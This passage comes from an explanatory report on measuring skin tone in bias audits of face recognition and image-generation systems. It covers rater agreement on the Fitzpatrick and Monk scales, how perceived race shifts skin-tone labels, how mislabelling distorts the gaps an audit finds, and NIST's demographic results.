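| VI | 42.8 (5.8) | −56° to −29° | −76° to 21° |

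The defence holds for the ends of the scale. The ranges for types I and VI barely touch, at 21 degrees, and the women who chose those types differed by an average of 25 units of lightness. Types I and II are also well separated from V and VI in the observers' ratings, since the interquartile ranges of II and V are 31 degrees apart. The labellers in New York were most accurate at the ends, but in Rotterdam the disagreements between participants and investigators were concentrated there.

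Most audits, however, divide the scale between types III and IV, where it separates people least well. The women who chose III and IV differed by only 3 units of lightness on average, while those within each type typically varied by 8 to 10. In the observers' ratings, the median angle was 25 degrees for type III and 11 degrees for type IV. Both are "tan" by the ITA classes, but an audit would put one in the lighter group and the other in the darker group. Gender Shades largely avoided this problem through its choice of parliaments, but Wilson and colleagues' study of pedestrians had no similar safeguard.

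An auditor could leave out types III and IV and compare only types I and II with types V and VI. This would make the groups more distinct but exclude a large share of people (43% of the Rotterdam sample). The evidence would still be indirect for face audits, because none of these studies used an instrument to check Fitzpatrick types that people had assigned from ordinary photographs of faces.

People at the two ends of the scale also tend to differ in race. In Sommers and colleagues' sample, all 21 women of type I were white and 128 of the 138 women of type VI were Black. To separate the effect of dark skin from other effects associated with race, an auditor would have to compare lighter- and darker-skinned people of the same race, but the types match measured colour least well within a race.

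## Consistency: rater agreement and the effect of perceived race

Most makers of image datasets have several people label skin tone in the same pictures and count how often the labels agree, because they have no instrument readings to check the labels against. Published agreement rates range from under 40% to over 90%, partly because researchers calculate agreement differently.

### Three ways to count agreement

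In Matias and colleagues' dataset of 42,313 photographs, one annotator placed all 3,564 people on Monk's ten tones, and two others independently labelled 1,000 of those people, 100 from each tone. On average, pairs of annotators chose the same tone for 38.8% of people and the same or a neighbouring tone for 88%. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.935.

Under exact agreement, two annotators who choose tones 4 and 5 for the same person are scored the same as two who choose 1 and 10. On a scale with many similar colours, even careful people will often differ by one step. Agreement within one step allows for such differences, but it is easier to reach on a short scale. Two people picking at random would be within one step of each other 28% of the time on a ten-step scale and 44% of the time on a six-step one.

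Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement between raters with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between labels that different raters gave the same person, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole set. Alpha is 1 if the raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance. On an ordered scale, researchers usually give large disagreements more weight, for example by squaring the number of steps between two labels.

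A rough calculation shows how the same labels can have 38.8% exact agreement and an alpha of 0.935. In 49.2% of pairs, the labels were one step apart, a squared difference of 1. If the remaining 12% were all two steps apart, a squared difference of 4, the observed disagreement (Dₒ) is 0.492 + 0.48, or about 0.97. If the labels are spread evenly over ten tones, the squared difference between two drawn at random averages 16.5. Alpha is then 1 − 0.97/16.5, or about 0.94, close to the published figure.

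Alpha is high here because the sample contains equal numbers of people from every tone, and the annotators rarely confused light skin with dark. In a sample spread evenly over only three neighbouring tones, Dₑ would be 1.33, and the same amount of disagreement would give an alpha of 0.27. The alpha of 0.935 is therefore somewhat reassuring for an auditor comparing the two ends of the scale, but the exact agreement of 38.8% is more relevant to one who divides people in the middle of the scale.

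The other 2,564 people in the dataset have a label from only one annotator. If that annotator tended to choose too dark a tone for some kinds of face, a classifier trained on the labels would learn to do the same. Testing might not reveal the error, because the same annotator labelled the test pictures. Matias and colleagues' classifier matched 43% of the test labels exactly and 87% within one step, about as well as the annotators matched each other. It did almost as well on example photographs that Monk had approved, but on two other datasets it matched only 26 to 27% exactly and 70 to 71% within one step. Those datasets had different labellers as well as different pictures, and either could explain the drop.

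### Fitzpatrick types from mugshots

Few auditors using Fitzpatrick types had checked whether people assign them to faces consistently. Krishnapriya, King and Bowyer (2021), in *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications*, asked three people to rate 1,949 mugshot-style photographs of African-American men. All three chose the same type for about a third of the photographs, two agreed on nearly all the rest, and all three chose different types for the remaining 5%.

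The researchers then tried to make the ratings more consistent. They put an example face for each type on the screen, but the raters agreed no better than before, and each still tended to favour different parts of the scale. Next they used software to correct the colours. All the men had stood in front of a grey background that should look the same in every picture, so the software adjusted each picture's red, green and blue until the background matched a standard grey. Agreement improved slightly. With both changes, every pair of raters differed by no more than one type for at least 89% of the photographs.

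That figure is less impressive than it looks, because all the men belonged to one racial group and their skin probably covered only part of the scale. If nearly all the labels were spread evenly across three neighbouring types, labels chosen at random from those types would agree within one type 78% of the time. The conditions were also unusually good, and Krishnapriya and colleagues expected labels to be much less consistent for photographs from the web.

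### Dermatologists, crowds and software

Dermatologists might be expected to agree more often because they use Fitzpatrick types at work. In *Towards Transparency in Dermatology Image Datasets with Skin Tone Annotations*, Groh, Harris and colleagues (2022) had three board-certified dermatologists label 320 textbook pictures of skin conditions. They compared these labels with those from crowd workers at two labelling companies, Scale AI and Centaur Labs, and those from software that computed the individual typology angle (ITA) from the pixels and converted it to a Fitzpatrick type.

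| Compared with each dermatologist | Same type | Within one type | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other dermatologists | 50–55% | 92–94% | 0.84–0.86 |
| Scale AI's workers | 48–58% | 91–94% | 0.86–0.88 |
| Centaur Labs' workers | 38–43% | 79–88% | 0.83–0.88 |
| Software | 27–40% | 69–76% | 0.52–0.57 |

Dermatologists chose the same type as each other only about half the time. This disagreement can greatly change the size of the test group for the darkest skin. One dermatologist put 13 of the pictures in type VI and another put 30 there, and they agreed on only 12. Merging the scale into two groups, types I–III and IV–VI, reduces the problem, but the same two dermatologists would still have put about 12% of the pictures in different groups.

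GPT-4o exactly matched a dermatologist's rating on 45.7% of the surgical figures, which is not far below the rate at which dermatologists match each other, although that rate comes from different pictures, most of which showed light skin.

The crowds did well partly because they were large. Scale AI collected at least 378 labels for each textbook picture. When Groh and colleagues averaged three of these labels per picture, the result correlated with one dermatologist's labels at 0.74. The correlation rose to 0.84 with 12 labels and levelled off near 0.88 with more. For most pictures in Fitzpatrick17k, the large dermatology dataset, Scale AI collected only four labels.

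Groh and colleagues checked 140 pictures from that dataset. For half of them, the two companies' labels were at most one type apart. On those pictures, the crowds agreed with dermatologists as well as dermatologists agreed with each other. The other half came from the roughly 9% of pictures on which the companies differed by more. On these, the dermatologists' correlations with each other fell to between 0.59 and 0.66, and the crowds' correlations with the dermatologists fell to between 0.32 and 0.63. An auditor could follow Groh and colleagues' suggestion and have experts review only the pictures on which crowds disagree, but the experts disagree more on those pictures too.

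Software did much better on the mugshots. In the study by Krishnapriya and colleagues, it matched the raters' combined label exactly for about 56% of photographs and was within one type for at least 96%. They had adjusted the boundaries between types to fit those photographs, but Groh and colleagues had also tuned theirs. The more important difference is probably that the mugshots had a grey background, which served as a reference. The textbook pictures had no such reference, and many showed diseased skin. The software had trouble finding healthy skin to measure in them, and sometimes counted a dark-skinned patient's white underwear as skin.

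### The picture, the scale and the rater's country

How an auditor sets up the labelling can also affect consistency. Barrett and colleagues followed their review of 50 papers with an experiment on 165 annotators in the United States. Each annotator labelled six pictures, either of faces or of skin conditions with little or no face visible. They saw Fitzpatrick's six colours or Monk's ten, arranged from light to dark or from dark to light. Annotators marked a range on a continuous scale rather than choosing one colour, so the researchers could measure both how unsure each person was and how much people differed.

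Annotators agreed more about faces than about skin conditions. Agreement did not differ significantly between Fitzpatrick's colours and Monk's. Annotators generally marked narrower ranges when the scale ran from dark to light, except when they used Fitzpatrick's colours on pictures of skin conditions. A narrower range shows only that the annotator felt more certain, and the researchers had no instrument readings to test whether those labels were more accurate. They found no significant effect of the annotator's own skin tone, but 78% of the annotators were white, so the experiment could easily have missed one.

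Faces may be easier to label because they are free of disease and show more skin. Barrett and colleagues suggest that annotators can also see the person's likely race and use it as a guide. They note that Krishnapriya's group offered a similar explanation for why people rated faces more consistently than software did. If so, some of the agreement in face datasets comes from shared ideas about race.

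Raters in different countries may have different ideas of what counts as light or dark. Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues tested this in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023). They photographed 19 people, covering all ten of Monk's tones, in good and poor light. Monk, a co-author, approved a reference label for each person. Five photographers in India and five in the United States then labelled the pictures. The researchers chose photographers because, in a pilot, dermatologists had tended to judge the skin hidden under people's clothes instead of the skin in the picture.

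The median label was within one tone of Monk's for 88.9% of pictures in India and 83.4% in the United States. One person in the set received tones 3 to 5 from the Indian photographers and 5 to 7 from the American ones. But differences between the countries were statistically significant for only three pictures, and with so many pictures compared, a few would differ by chance.

Stronger evidence came from trained crowd workers in Brazil, Ghana, Hungary, India and the Philippines. Five workers in each country labelled each picture. Schumann and colleagues measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, which, like alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and tends to be higher when the people pictured vary more. Within each country, it ranged from 0.90 to 0.96 for well-lit pictures and from 0.82 to 0.95 for poorly lit ones. But labels differed systematically between countries. The median of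 all 25 labels was within one tone of Monk's label for all but one person.

The workers were almost as consistent on 86,809 faces in ordinary web pictures, with correlations between 0.875 and 0.91. Schumann and colleagues therefore recommend ten raters instead of the usual three for a difficult picture, with two from each of five regions, which should even out regional differences. But Monk also judged from photographs, so the match with his labels shows that the workers used the scale as he intended. Checking whether they were right about the people's skin would require measuring it with an instrument.

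None of these researchers tested von Luschan's tiles on photographs. Schumann and colleagues expect that 36 shades would overload raters and reduce agreement. That is plausible because many neighbouring colours on the San Francisco paper copy looked alike.

### Two grey faces

Psychologists studied the effect of race on perceived skin tone well before auditors began labelling photographs. In 2006 Daniel Levin and Mahzarin Banaji made two average faces in shades of grey, one with typically Black features and one with typically white features, and adjusted them so that both gave off the same amount of light on average. According to a summary by Lyngs, Cohen and colleagues in *Hearing in color*, American viewers saw the face with white features as lighter. Readers can look for the effect themselves in versions of the two faces on Levin's laboratory page at Vanderbilt University.

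The two pictures match only on average. The Black face has a darker jaw and brighter patches on the cheekbones and brow, and patterns like these can change how light a surface looks. Other researchers later blurred both faces so heavily that most viewers could not tell their race. In each of four runs of the experiment, between 61% and 72% of the viewers who judged both faces to be the same race still picked the blurred Black face as the darker one. Shading could therefore explain why the original faces look different, whatever race viewers think they are.

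This objection does not apply to all of Levin and Banaji's evidence. They also found the effect, though smaller, with line drawings in a uniform grey, which have no shading. *Is Low-Level Visual Experience Cognitively Penetrable?* (Bitter, 2014) discusses another of their results, in which viewers judged racially ambiguous faces to be lighter when they were labelled "White" than when they were labelled "Black". Shading is a poor explanation for an effect that depends on the label. However, the viewers knew that the study was about how people see the shading of faces of different races, and some may have adjusted their answers to fit.

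Bitter and others ask whether a belief about race can change what a person sees or only what that person reports. The distinction matters less to an auditor, because the dataset contains only the report. A rater who sees a face correctly but chooses a darker tone because the person is Black still produces the wrong label. Names can have a similar effect. In a survey experiment, a significant share of people rated the same face as darker when it came with a distinctively Hispanic name.

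### Race in people's ratings of themselves

Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024), in *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, tested how race affects ratings on scales that auditors use, and checked the ratings against colorimeter measurements. They began with self-ratings, which need no photograph. At two sites, 1,747 volunteers chose a Fitzpatrick description, one of Monk's ten colours, and a colour from a new ten-step scale built from colorimeter readings. The researchers then modelled how the ratings depended on measured colour, race and other factors.

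| | Fitzpatrick | Monk | New colorimetric scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in answers the model explained | 30% | 57% | 61% |
| Difference in L* equivalent to one step | 14.7 | 7.4 | 4.9 |
| Difference in L* equivalent to being Black instead of white | 4.7 | 8.6 | 6.0 |

The percentages in the top row are not fully comparable because the Fitzpatrick model used only measured colour and race, while the other two also included the test site and whether the colours appeared on a white or grey background. But the next row also shows that Fitzpatrick answers were less sensitive to skin colour. The volunteers' L* ranged from about 30 to 70, so at 14.7 units per type, the darkest and lightest volunteers would differ by fewer than three types if they were alike in race and hue.

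White volunteers rated themselves lighter than Black volunteers with the same measured skin lightness did. The difference was about a third of a type on Fitzpatrick's scale and about 1.2 steps on each of the two colour scales. This looks like a matching error on the colour scales, but on Fitzpatrick's it could partly reflect real differences in how people burn.

Small changes in presentation affected ratings almost as much as race did. People chose colours 0.7 of a step lighter on Monk's scale, and 1.1 steps lighter on the new one, when the scale appeared on a white background instead of a grey one. Ratings also differed by about half a step between the two test sites. Two companies could therefore report different tones for the same people if one company's labellers see the scale on white and the other's see it on grey.

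### Race in ratings of photographs

The effect of race was larger when people rated someone else. Cook and colleagues chose eight people from an earlier study, the ones with the highest and lowest measured lightness in each of four groups (Black women, Black men, white women and white men). Three cameras had photographed each person on the same day. Each of 1,523 raters saw one photograph of every person and chose the closest colour on either Monk's scale or the new one. The researchers did not use Fitzpatrick's scale in this part.

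Raters placed white subjects about two steps lighter than Black subjects of equal measured lightness (2.1 steps on Monk's scale and 2.2 on the new one). Skin lightness alone would have to differ by 17.6 units of L* to change ratings as much on Monk's scale, or by 13.3 units on the new one. On Monk's scale, the average rating was below 5 for every photograph of a white subject and above 5 for every photograph of a Black subject, even though two of the Black subjects had skin about as light as that of two of the white subjects. The lightness of the faces in the photographs did not divide by race in this way, so the cameras had not created the difference in ratings.

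Asian, Black, Hispanic and white raters all showed this pattern. Black raters gave faces slightly lighter ratings than white raters, by about 0.3 of a step. Around 250 people rated each photograph on each scale, so averaging removed nearly all the random error but not the effect of race. A larger or more varied group of raters, as Schumann and colleagues recommend, can cancel out differences between groups of raters but not a tendency they share. Cook and colleagues recruited their raters at only two sites, so raters in other countries might not share this tendency.

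The ratings were also consistent by the usual standards, with intraclass correlations from 0.81 to 0.92. A dataset developer who saw only those figures would have had no reason to suspect that race had affected the labels.

Unlike Howard and colleagues' software, human raters could adjust for differences between cameras, which gave them one clear advantage. Faces from one camera were on average about 23 L* units darker than faces from another, but people's ratings changed only as much as they would have for a real difference of 5 or 6 units. Raters therefore corrected most of the error from exposure, although they introduced another error related to race.

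Eight is a small number of faces, and only some of them can be compared at equal lightness. The margins of error are narrow because there were many raters, so they don't indicate whether the results would hold for other faces. Some of the effect may also come from differences in facial features that change how light the skin looks, even if the rater isn't thinking about race. For example, Cook and colleagues cite evidence that redder lips make skin look lighter and darker lips make it look darker.

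The way the researchers picked the eight people could also have slightly exaggerated the effect. Measurement error may account for part of the highest reading in a group, so the lightest Black subjects may have been slightly darker than the colorimeter showed. But readings from the two sides of the same face differed by an average Delta E of only 3.5, which is small compared with an effect of 13 to 18 units.

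### How race gets back into a skin-tone audit

Suppose a Black woman and a white woman have the same measured skin colour. If raters treat them as they treated the eight people in the experiment, they might rate the white woman as tone 4 on the Monk scale and the Black woman as tone 6. An auditor who splits the scale in the middle would put them in different groups. The auditor would report the results by skin tone, even though the women were in different groups only because of their perceived race.

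Buolamwini and Gebru used skin type partly to avoid racial labels, but a person's perceived race can still affect the skin type a rater assigns. This effect is most harmful in the cases that could separate skin colour from race, such as light-skinned Black people, whom raters may label as darker than they are. In Gender Shades, it would rarely have moved anyone between the lighter and darker groups, because most of the politicians were near the ends of the range. Nobody has measured the size of this effect for Fitzpatrick types assigned from photographs, since Cook and colleagues tested only the two colour scales that way.

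Instructions might reduce the effect of perceived race on ratings. Matias and colleagues told their annotators, in a ten-page guide, not to infer skin tone from race, whereas Cook and colleagues only asked raters for the closest match to a person's complexion. But Matias and colleagues had no colorimeter readings for the people in their photographs, so they could not check whether the instruction worked.

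If perceived race influenced the annotator's labels, Matias and colleagues' classifier may have learned to use race too. The classifier came within one tone of the annotator's label about 90% of the time when given the whole picture, but only 76% when given just the skin of the face (both figures give more weight to the rarer tones). Matias and colleagues think the rest of the picture helps the classifier allow for lighting. But it also contains hair and other features from which a model could infer race, and doing so would help the classifier match the labels if the annotator had also used race.

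## Inference: what a gap between skin-tone groups shows

An audit may find that a system fails more often on the darker group even when some skin-tone labels are wrong. Wrong labels can make this gap look smaller than it is, or create one where skin tone makes no difference. The effect depends on whether the system also tends to fail on the mislabelled photographs.

### Random mistakes shrink a gap

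Suppose a face recognition system fails on 1% of lighter-skinned people and 5% of darker-skinned people. The test includes equal numbers of both, and labellers put a random 20% of each group into the other. The group labelled lighter is now 80% lighter-skinned and 20% darker-skinned, so its error rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5%, or 1.8%. The error rate for the group labelled darker is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 1%, or 4.2%. The auditor therefore measures a gap of 2.4 percentage points, when the true gap is 4.

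For groups of equal size, if labellers misplace a share *m* of each at random, the rule is:

observed gap = (1 − 2*m*) × true gap

The observed gap is 60% of the true gap when *m* is 0.2, and zero when *m* is 0.5, because the labels are then no better than chance. An auditor who knew *m* could recover the true gap by dividing the observed gap by 1 − 2*m*, but estimating *m* requires measuring the skin of at least some of the people.

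Mislabelling skin tone hides more of the gap in error rates when one group is small, as darker-skinned people are in many face datasets. Suppose a system's true error rate is 5% for darker-skinned people and 1% for lighter-skinned people, and the dataset contains 100 darker-skinned and 900 lighter-skinned people. If 20% of each group is mislabelled, the group labelled darker contains 180 lighter-skinned people and only 80 darker-skinned ones. Its error rate is 2.2%, against 1.1% for the group labelled lighter, so the auditor measures just over a quarter of the true gap.

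In practice, labellers confuse neighbouring tones far more often than tones at opposite ends of a scale. If a system's error rate rises steadily as skin gets darker, its error rates for the people placed in the wrong group are near the middle of its range, so mislabelling shrinks the gap less than the rule predicts.

Random mistakes are therefore a poor reason to dismiss a gap that an audit has found, because the true gap is probably larger. An audit that found no gap may have missed one because of these mistakes, especially if it included few dark-skinned people.

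### Mistakes that create a gap

Suppose the test consists of 1,000 people with exactly the same skin colour. The camera underexposed 200 of the photographs, and the system fails on 5% of those and 1% of the rest. Labellers who see only the photographs put the 200 dim faces in the darker group and the other 800 in the lighter one. The auditor then reports error rates of 5% for the darker group and 1% for the lighter one. These rates are correct for darker and lighter photographs, but it would be wrong to read them as a difference between people with darker and lighter skin, because everyone in the test has the same skin colour.

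*Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (2022) divided photographs from a working face recognition operation into five levels, from strongly underexposed to strongly overexposed. Pairs of dim photographs and pairs of very bright ones produced more false matches than pairs of medium brightness. Pairs that differed strongly in brightness produced fewer. The brightness of a face depends on both skin and exposure, and these results do not separate the two, but they show how an auditor who sorted the same photographs by apparent tone could find extra errors at both ends of the scale.

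Bad exposure can also hide a gap. If a strong flash makes dark-skinned people look lighter, raters may put them in the lighter group, and the system's failures on their pictures may then raise that group's error rate. Perceived race can create a gap, as dim lighting can, if raters choose darker tones for Black faces and the system fails more often on those faces for reasons unrelated to colour.

Labelling mistakes that have nothing to do with the system's failures hide bias. Mistakes that share a cause with those failures can invent it.

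### Lightness mistaken for race

Auditors often try to find the cause of a gap by putting several characteristics into one statistical model and seeing which of them predict the system's scores. Howard and colleagues tested this method on scores whose cause they already knew. They took the sex, age and colorimeter reading of each of their 345 volunteers and used them to make up a score for how similar two photographs of that person were:

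score = 0.8 + 0.01 × sex + 0.01 × age + 0.01 × lightness + random noise

They had rescaled age and lightness so that one unit was one standard deviation. Race did not enter the formula.

The researchers then treated the formula as unknown. They drew 1,000 random samples of the volunteers and, for each sample, used a standard procedure to select from sex, age, lightness and race. The procedure keeps a variable if it improves the model's fit by more than a set penalty. They ran it once with lightness from the colorimeter and again with lightness from loosely controlled photographs, taken in one building with various cameras on various days.

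| Source of the lightness values | Models that included lightness | Models that included race |
|---|---|---|
| Colorimeter | 97.2% | 16.5% |
| Loosely controlled photographs | 29.2% | 99.6% |

The 16.5% is close to the rate expected by chance, since a variable with no effect passes this kind of test about 16% of the time. When those models included race, its estimated effect was negligible. With the photographs, nearly every model included race, and the estimated effect of lightness fell from 0.01 to 0.003.

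This happened because race predicted a volunteer's real skin colour better than lightness in the photographs did, so the procedure used race as a substitute for the lightness that the photographs did not record. Self-reported Fitzpatrick types would probably have had the same problem, because they too predicted lightness less well than race did.

An auditor who recorded only skin tone could make the opposite mistake, concluding that skin tone caused a gap that actually came from how many faces of each race the developers had trained the system on.

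### Missed matches and the camera

Dark skin can contribute to missed matches (false non-matches) by making a usable photograph harder to take. Krishnapriya and colleagues summarise a 2019 study of 562 people by Cook and others. Cook's team estimated how much light each person's face reflected by comparing it with the grey background of a controlled photograph. People with darker skin took longer to photograph, and two pictures of the same darker-skinned person got lower similarity scores. Skin reflectance predicted the scores better than self-reported race did.

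A lower score causes an error only if it falls below the operator's threshold for a match. The effect also varied between the cameras in the study, which suggests that an operator could reduce it by changing the camera or the lighting.

Other evidence points to image quality. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) describes tests in which African Americans had more missed matches than white people in lower-quality pictures, but fewer in mugshots. If dark skin itself made faces hard to recognise, better photographs might narrow the gap but would be unlikely to reverse it.

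### Dark skin and false matches

The mugshots that Krishnapriya and colleagues used to test agreement between raters came from research on whether dark skin causes false matches. They included only African-American men, so that differences of race or sex could not affect the result. A face recognition program had scored every pair of photographs for similarity. The researchers took 500 pairs of different men from the middle of the range of scores and 500 from the top end, where false matches are most likely. The pairs from the top end scored just above a threshold that only one in 10,000 pairs of different men passes.

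The top-scoring pairs did not include more dark-skinned men, as would be expected if dark skin caused false matches. In both samples, raters chose type V most often, followed by IV, VI and III. The result was the same with a second program and when six raters judged colour-corrected pictures. However, pairs of men with the same skin tone were more common among the top scores. A shared skin tone, whether dark or medium, may therefore have raised a pair's match score.

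This is reasonable evidence against a large effect of darker skin among Black men, but the raters often disagreed, and random rating errors would have shrunk any real difference between the samples. Averaging six ratings reduces this problem. The sample also contained almost nobody of type I or II, and mugshots are taken in controlled lighting, so they exclude the dim photographs in which dark skin is most likely to matter.

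Krishnapriya and colleagues had earlier found a different reason for the higher rate of false matches among African Americans. Pairs of photographs of African Americans got higher similarity scores than pairs of white people, whether the two photographs showed the same person or different people. When everyone is judged by the same threshold, higher scores produce more false matches and fewer missed matches. An auditor who counted only missed matches would therefore conclude that the program worked better for African Americans, while one who counted only false matches would conclude that it worked worse for them.

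Some results are hard to explain by skin tone. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* cites a study in which Black men under 40 had more false matches than white men of the same age, but white men had more among those aged 40 or over. In Janus, a set of face images with skin-tone ratings, accuracy generally fell as skin got darker, but it was not lowest for type VI. In 2021, Krishnapriya and colleagues knew of no research that conclusively showed darker skin to be a primary cause of recognition errors.

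### Face shape, hair and make-up

Face recognition programs make more errors on women than on men, even within one racial group. One widely used program missed more matches for women than for men among white, Black and Asian people, and made more false matches for women among white and Black people. Skin colour is unlikely to explain these differences. Men's and women's faces also differ in shape. In one sample of young white North Americans, men's faces were on average 9.5 millimetres taller than women's from the bridge of the nose to the chin, but only 2.6 millimetres wider between the outer corners of the eyes. Hairstyles and make-up differ too, and customs for both vary between cultures. A comparison of Black and white faces therefore involves much more than skin colour.

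The same problem affects gender classifiers, which Gender Shades tested, although newspapers often reported its results as being about face recognition. Muthukumar and colleagues later re-examined classifiers of this kind and concluded that skin tone was probably not the reason for the gap. When they digitally changed only the skin tone in photographs, the classifiers' answers stayed largely the same. Cropping out the hair showed that it did not explain the gap either. Their evidence pointed to the lips, eyes and cheeks, including make-up, which the classifiers associated with women.

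Editing the skin tone in a photograph is a better test of cause than comparing different people, because only one thing changes. But it doesn't test how skin tone affects the way the camera captures the image. A classifier could give the same result after the edit and still fail on a photograph of a dark-skinned woman whose features are hidden in shadow.

These experiments do not overturn Gender Shades, which found a real gap and left open whether skin tone itself was the cause.

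### What NIST compares

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the largest public tests of face recognition. Its *FRTE Demographics* breaks down algorithms' results by people's region of birth, age and sex, not by skin tone. It measures false matches by comparing good frontal portraits of two different people of the same sex, age group and region. It measures missed matches by comparing good portraits with poorer photographs from airport immigration desks.

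NIST attributes missed matches and false matches largely to different causes. Missed matches depend strongly on image quality and become more common when a camera underexposes dark-skinned people, overexposes fair-skinned people or photographs a tall person from the wrong angle. False match rates differ between groups even in excellent photographs. False matches arise mainly from similarities between faces, and an algorithm may handle a group badly because its training data included too few people from that group.

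For many of the algorithms NIST tested in 2019, though not all, false-match rates differed between groups much more than missed-match rates did. In searches of a large database, the algorithms with the smallest differences between groups were also among the most accurate, so developers did not have to give up accuracy to treat groups alike.

Singal (2026) reported in September, in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, that the differences persisted in NIST's latest results for comparing one photograph with another. NIST scientist Patrick Grother (2026) also noted in a talk, *Face Recognition*, that false match rates still vary by group for most submitted algorithms. One algorithm from 2023 falsely matched about 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65, more than 200 times its rate for young Polish men. Some Chinese algorithms have low false match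 rates on Chinese faces, which fits the idea that training data matter.

### Why race and skin tone cannot replace each other

Skin colour overlaps widely between ethnic groups, so NIST's population groups are not a fair substitute for skin-tone groups. Lu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Skin Colour Does Not Define Ethnicity*, compared 14,532 instrument readings from eight ethnic groups. They counted two readings as a match if they differed by a Delta E of less than 2, which is too little for most people to notice. Across all pairs of groups, the median share of readings with a match in the other group was 89.4%.

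That figure overstates how similar the groups are. A reading has to match only one of hundreds or thousands of others, even if that one comes from an unusual person. The researchers also pooled readings from ten places on the body, including the palm, which is much lighter than the rest of the body in dark-skinned people. They therefore made a second comparison, in which they divided the range of possible colours into small cubes and counted the cubes that two groups shared. The median overlap was 60.5%, but this method also gives a cube with one reading as much weight as a cube with fifty.

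The averages and spreads are more useful to an auditor. White participants had an average L* of 61.2 (standard deviation 5.4), Chinese participants 59.8 (4.3) and African participants 39.6 (6.7). If each group's readings follow a bell curve, a cutoff at about 52 would misclassify 4% of the white and African readings. A cutoff between the white and Chinese averages would misclassify about 44% of each, which is little better than guessing. In this sample, skin colour therefore distinguishes African from white participants well but is almost no help in distinguishing Chinese from white participants.

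The table lists these averages beside false match rates from Grother's talk. Each rate is the 2023 algorithm's result for pairs of different men aged 20 to 35 from the same country.

| Group measured by Lu and colleagues | Average L* | Country in NIST's test | False match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 63.5 | Japan | 1 in 3,700 |
| White | 61.2 | Poland | 1 in 24,000 |
| Chinese | 59.8 | China | 1 in 3,900 |
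| Iraqi | 57.3 | Iraq | 1 in 6,000 |
| Thai | 56.4 | Thailand | 1 in 3,500 |
| Pakistani | 52.7 | Pakistan | 1 in 5,200 |
| African | 39.6 | Nigeria | 1 in 2,200 |

The false match rates do not follow skin colour. Japanese skin was slightly lighter than white skin, but Japanese men had more than six times the false match rate of Polish men. Pakistani skin was much darker than Japanese skin, yet Pakistani men had a lower rate. Nigerian men had the highest rate in the table, but Vietnamese men, whose skin Lu and colleagues did not measure, had a higher rate, at 1 in 1,600. The comparison is rough because the skin readings and the photographs come from different people and because the rates come from a single algorithm.

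An auditor who sorted these men by skin tone would put the Japanese and Polish men in the same lighter group, and the group's average would hide the difference between them even if the labels were accurate. Sorting by race can hide differences by skin tone. If a camera underexposes only the darkest faces, an average for all Black people will include many whom it photographs well, so the problem will look smaller than it is for those affected. An auditor who wants to find both problems has to record race and skin colour separately.

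### Finding a disparity and explaining it

To detect a disparity, an auditor needs labels that put most people in the right group, enough people in each group, and photographs like those the system will process in use. The auditor does not need to know what causes the disparity. NIST's 2019 report listed "analyze cause and effect" among the things it had not done, but that omission did not make its error rates wrong.

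ISO/IEC's *Quantifying biometric system performance variation across demographic groups* (2024), the international standard for such tests, also gives no guidance on establishing causes. It classes skin lightness as a biological characteristic and ethnicity as a social construct. It covers continuous variables as well as categories, so an auditor with colorimeter readings need not divide people into "lighter" and "darker". It does not apply to programs that estimate gender, so it does not cover audits like Gender Shades. A revision of the standard began in January 2025, according to DIN, the German standards body.

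Under the standard, an auditor can express a disparity as a difference or as a ratio, and the two can move in opposite directions. If a developer cuts a system's error rate from 1% to 0.1% for one group and from 5% to 1% for another, the difference falls from 4 percentage points to 0.9, but the ratio doubles from 5 to 10. Whether the gap has narrowed or widened therefore depends on which measure the auditor uses.

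The disparity that people experience also depends on where an operator uses the system. In one of Grother's examples, a database holds 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another. The algorithm falsely matches different people once in 100,000 comparisons within the smaller group, once in 10 million within the larger, and never across groups. If the operator searches for 1,000 people from each group who are not in the database, the system will produce about 200 false matches for the smaller group and 8 for the larger. The false match rates differ by a factor of 100, but the numbers of false matches differ by a factor of 25, because the larger group has four times as many people in the database to be mistaken for.

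Explaining a disparity takes a different kind of study, which changes one factor or compares people who differ in only one. Researchers have to be careful about what they hold constant. Picture quality was a rival explanation for the gap in Gender Shades, which rightly checked it by looking at South Africa alone. In the 2019 study by Cook and others, poor pictures were part of how dark skin led to lower scores. A researcher who compared only pictures of equal quality might find no disparity left, but an automated gate would still reject a dark-skinned traveller whom the camera had underexposed.

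The right fix depends on the cause. Better lighting may help the traveller at the gate, but it would do little for two Nigerian women whom an algorithm confuses in excellent portraits. For them, the developer might need more varied training data. The operator could also raise the match threshold, which would reduce false matches but cause more missed matches. An audit by skin tone can show that people with darker skin get worse results, but not which of these changes to make.

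## Generated images: labelling people who do not exist

An image generator can do harm by spreading stereotypes, for example if nearly every "doctor" it produces has light skin and nearly every "inmate" has dark skin. In *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) reviewed 36 papers on such bias and found that most auditors sort the depicted people into groups and count them. An auditor of face recognition could in principle find the person in a photograph and measure her skin, but nobody can do that for a generated face because the person does not exist.

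### What a correct label could mean

Fitzpatrick types describe how skin reacts to the sun, but a woman in a generated image has no skin to react or to measure with a colorimeter. She also has no ancestry or identity that would give her a race. Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) note in *Stable Bias* that such figures have no inherent gender or ethnicity, but have features that viewers interpret as social markers. An auditor can therefore label only apparent skin tone and perceived race.

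Computer-graphics characters come closer to having a skin colour of their own, because one must be set before the software can draw them. Schneider, Menezes and colleagues (2026), in *True to Tone?*, took skin colours from 827 photographs, applied them to a digital character and rendered it under three lighting set-ups. They compared the rendered pictures with the original colours and found consistently larger errors for darker skin. An auditor of an image generator has only a prompt and a picture, and so has no original colour to compare the picture with.

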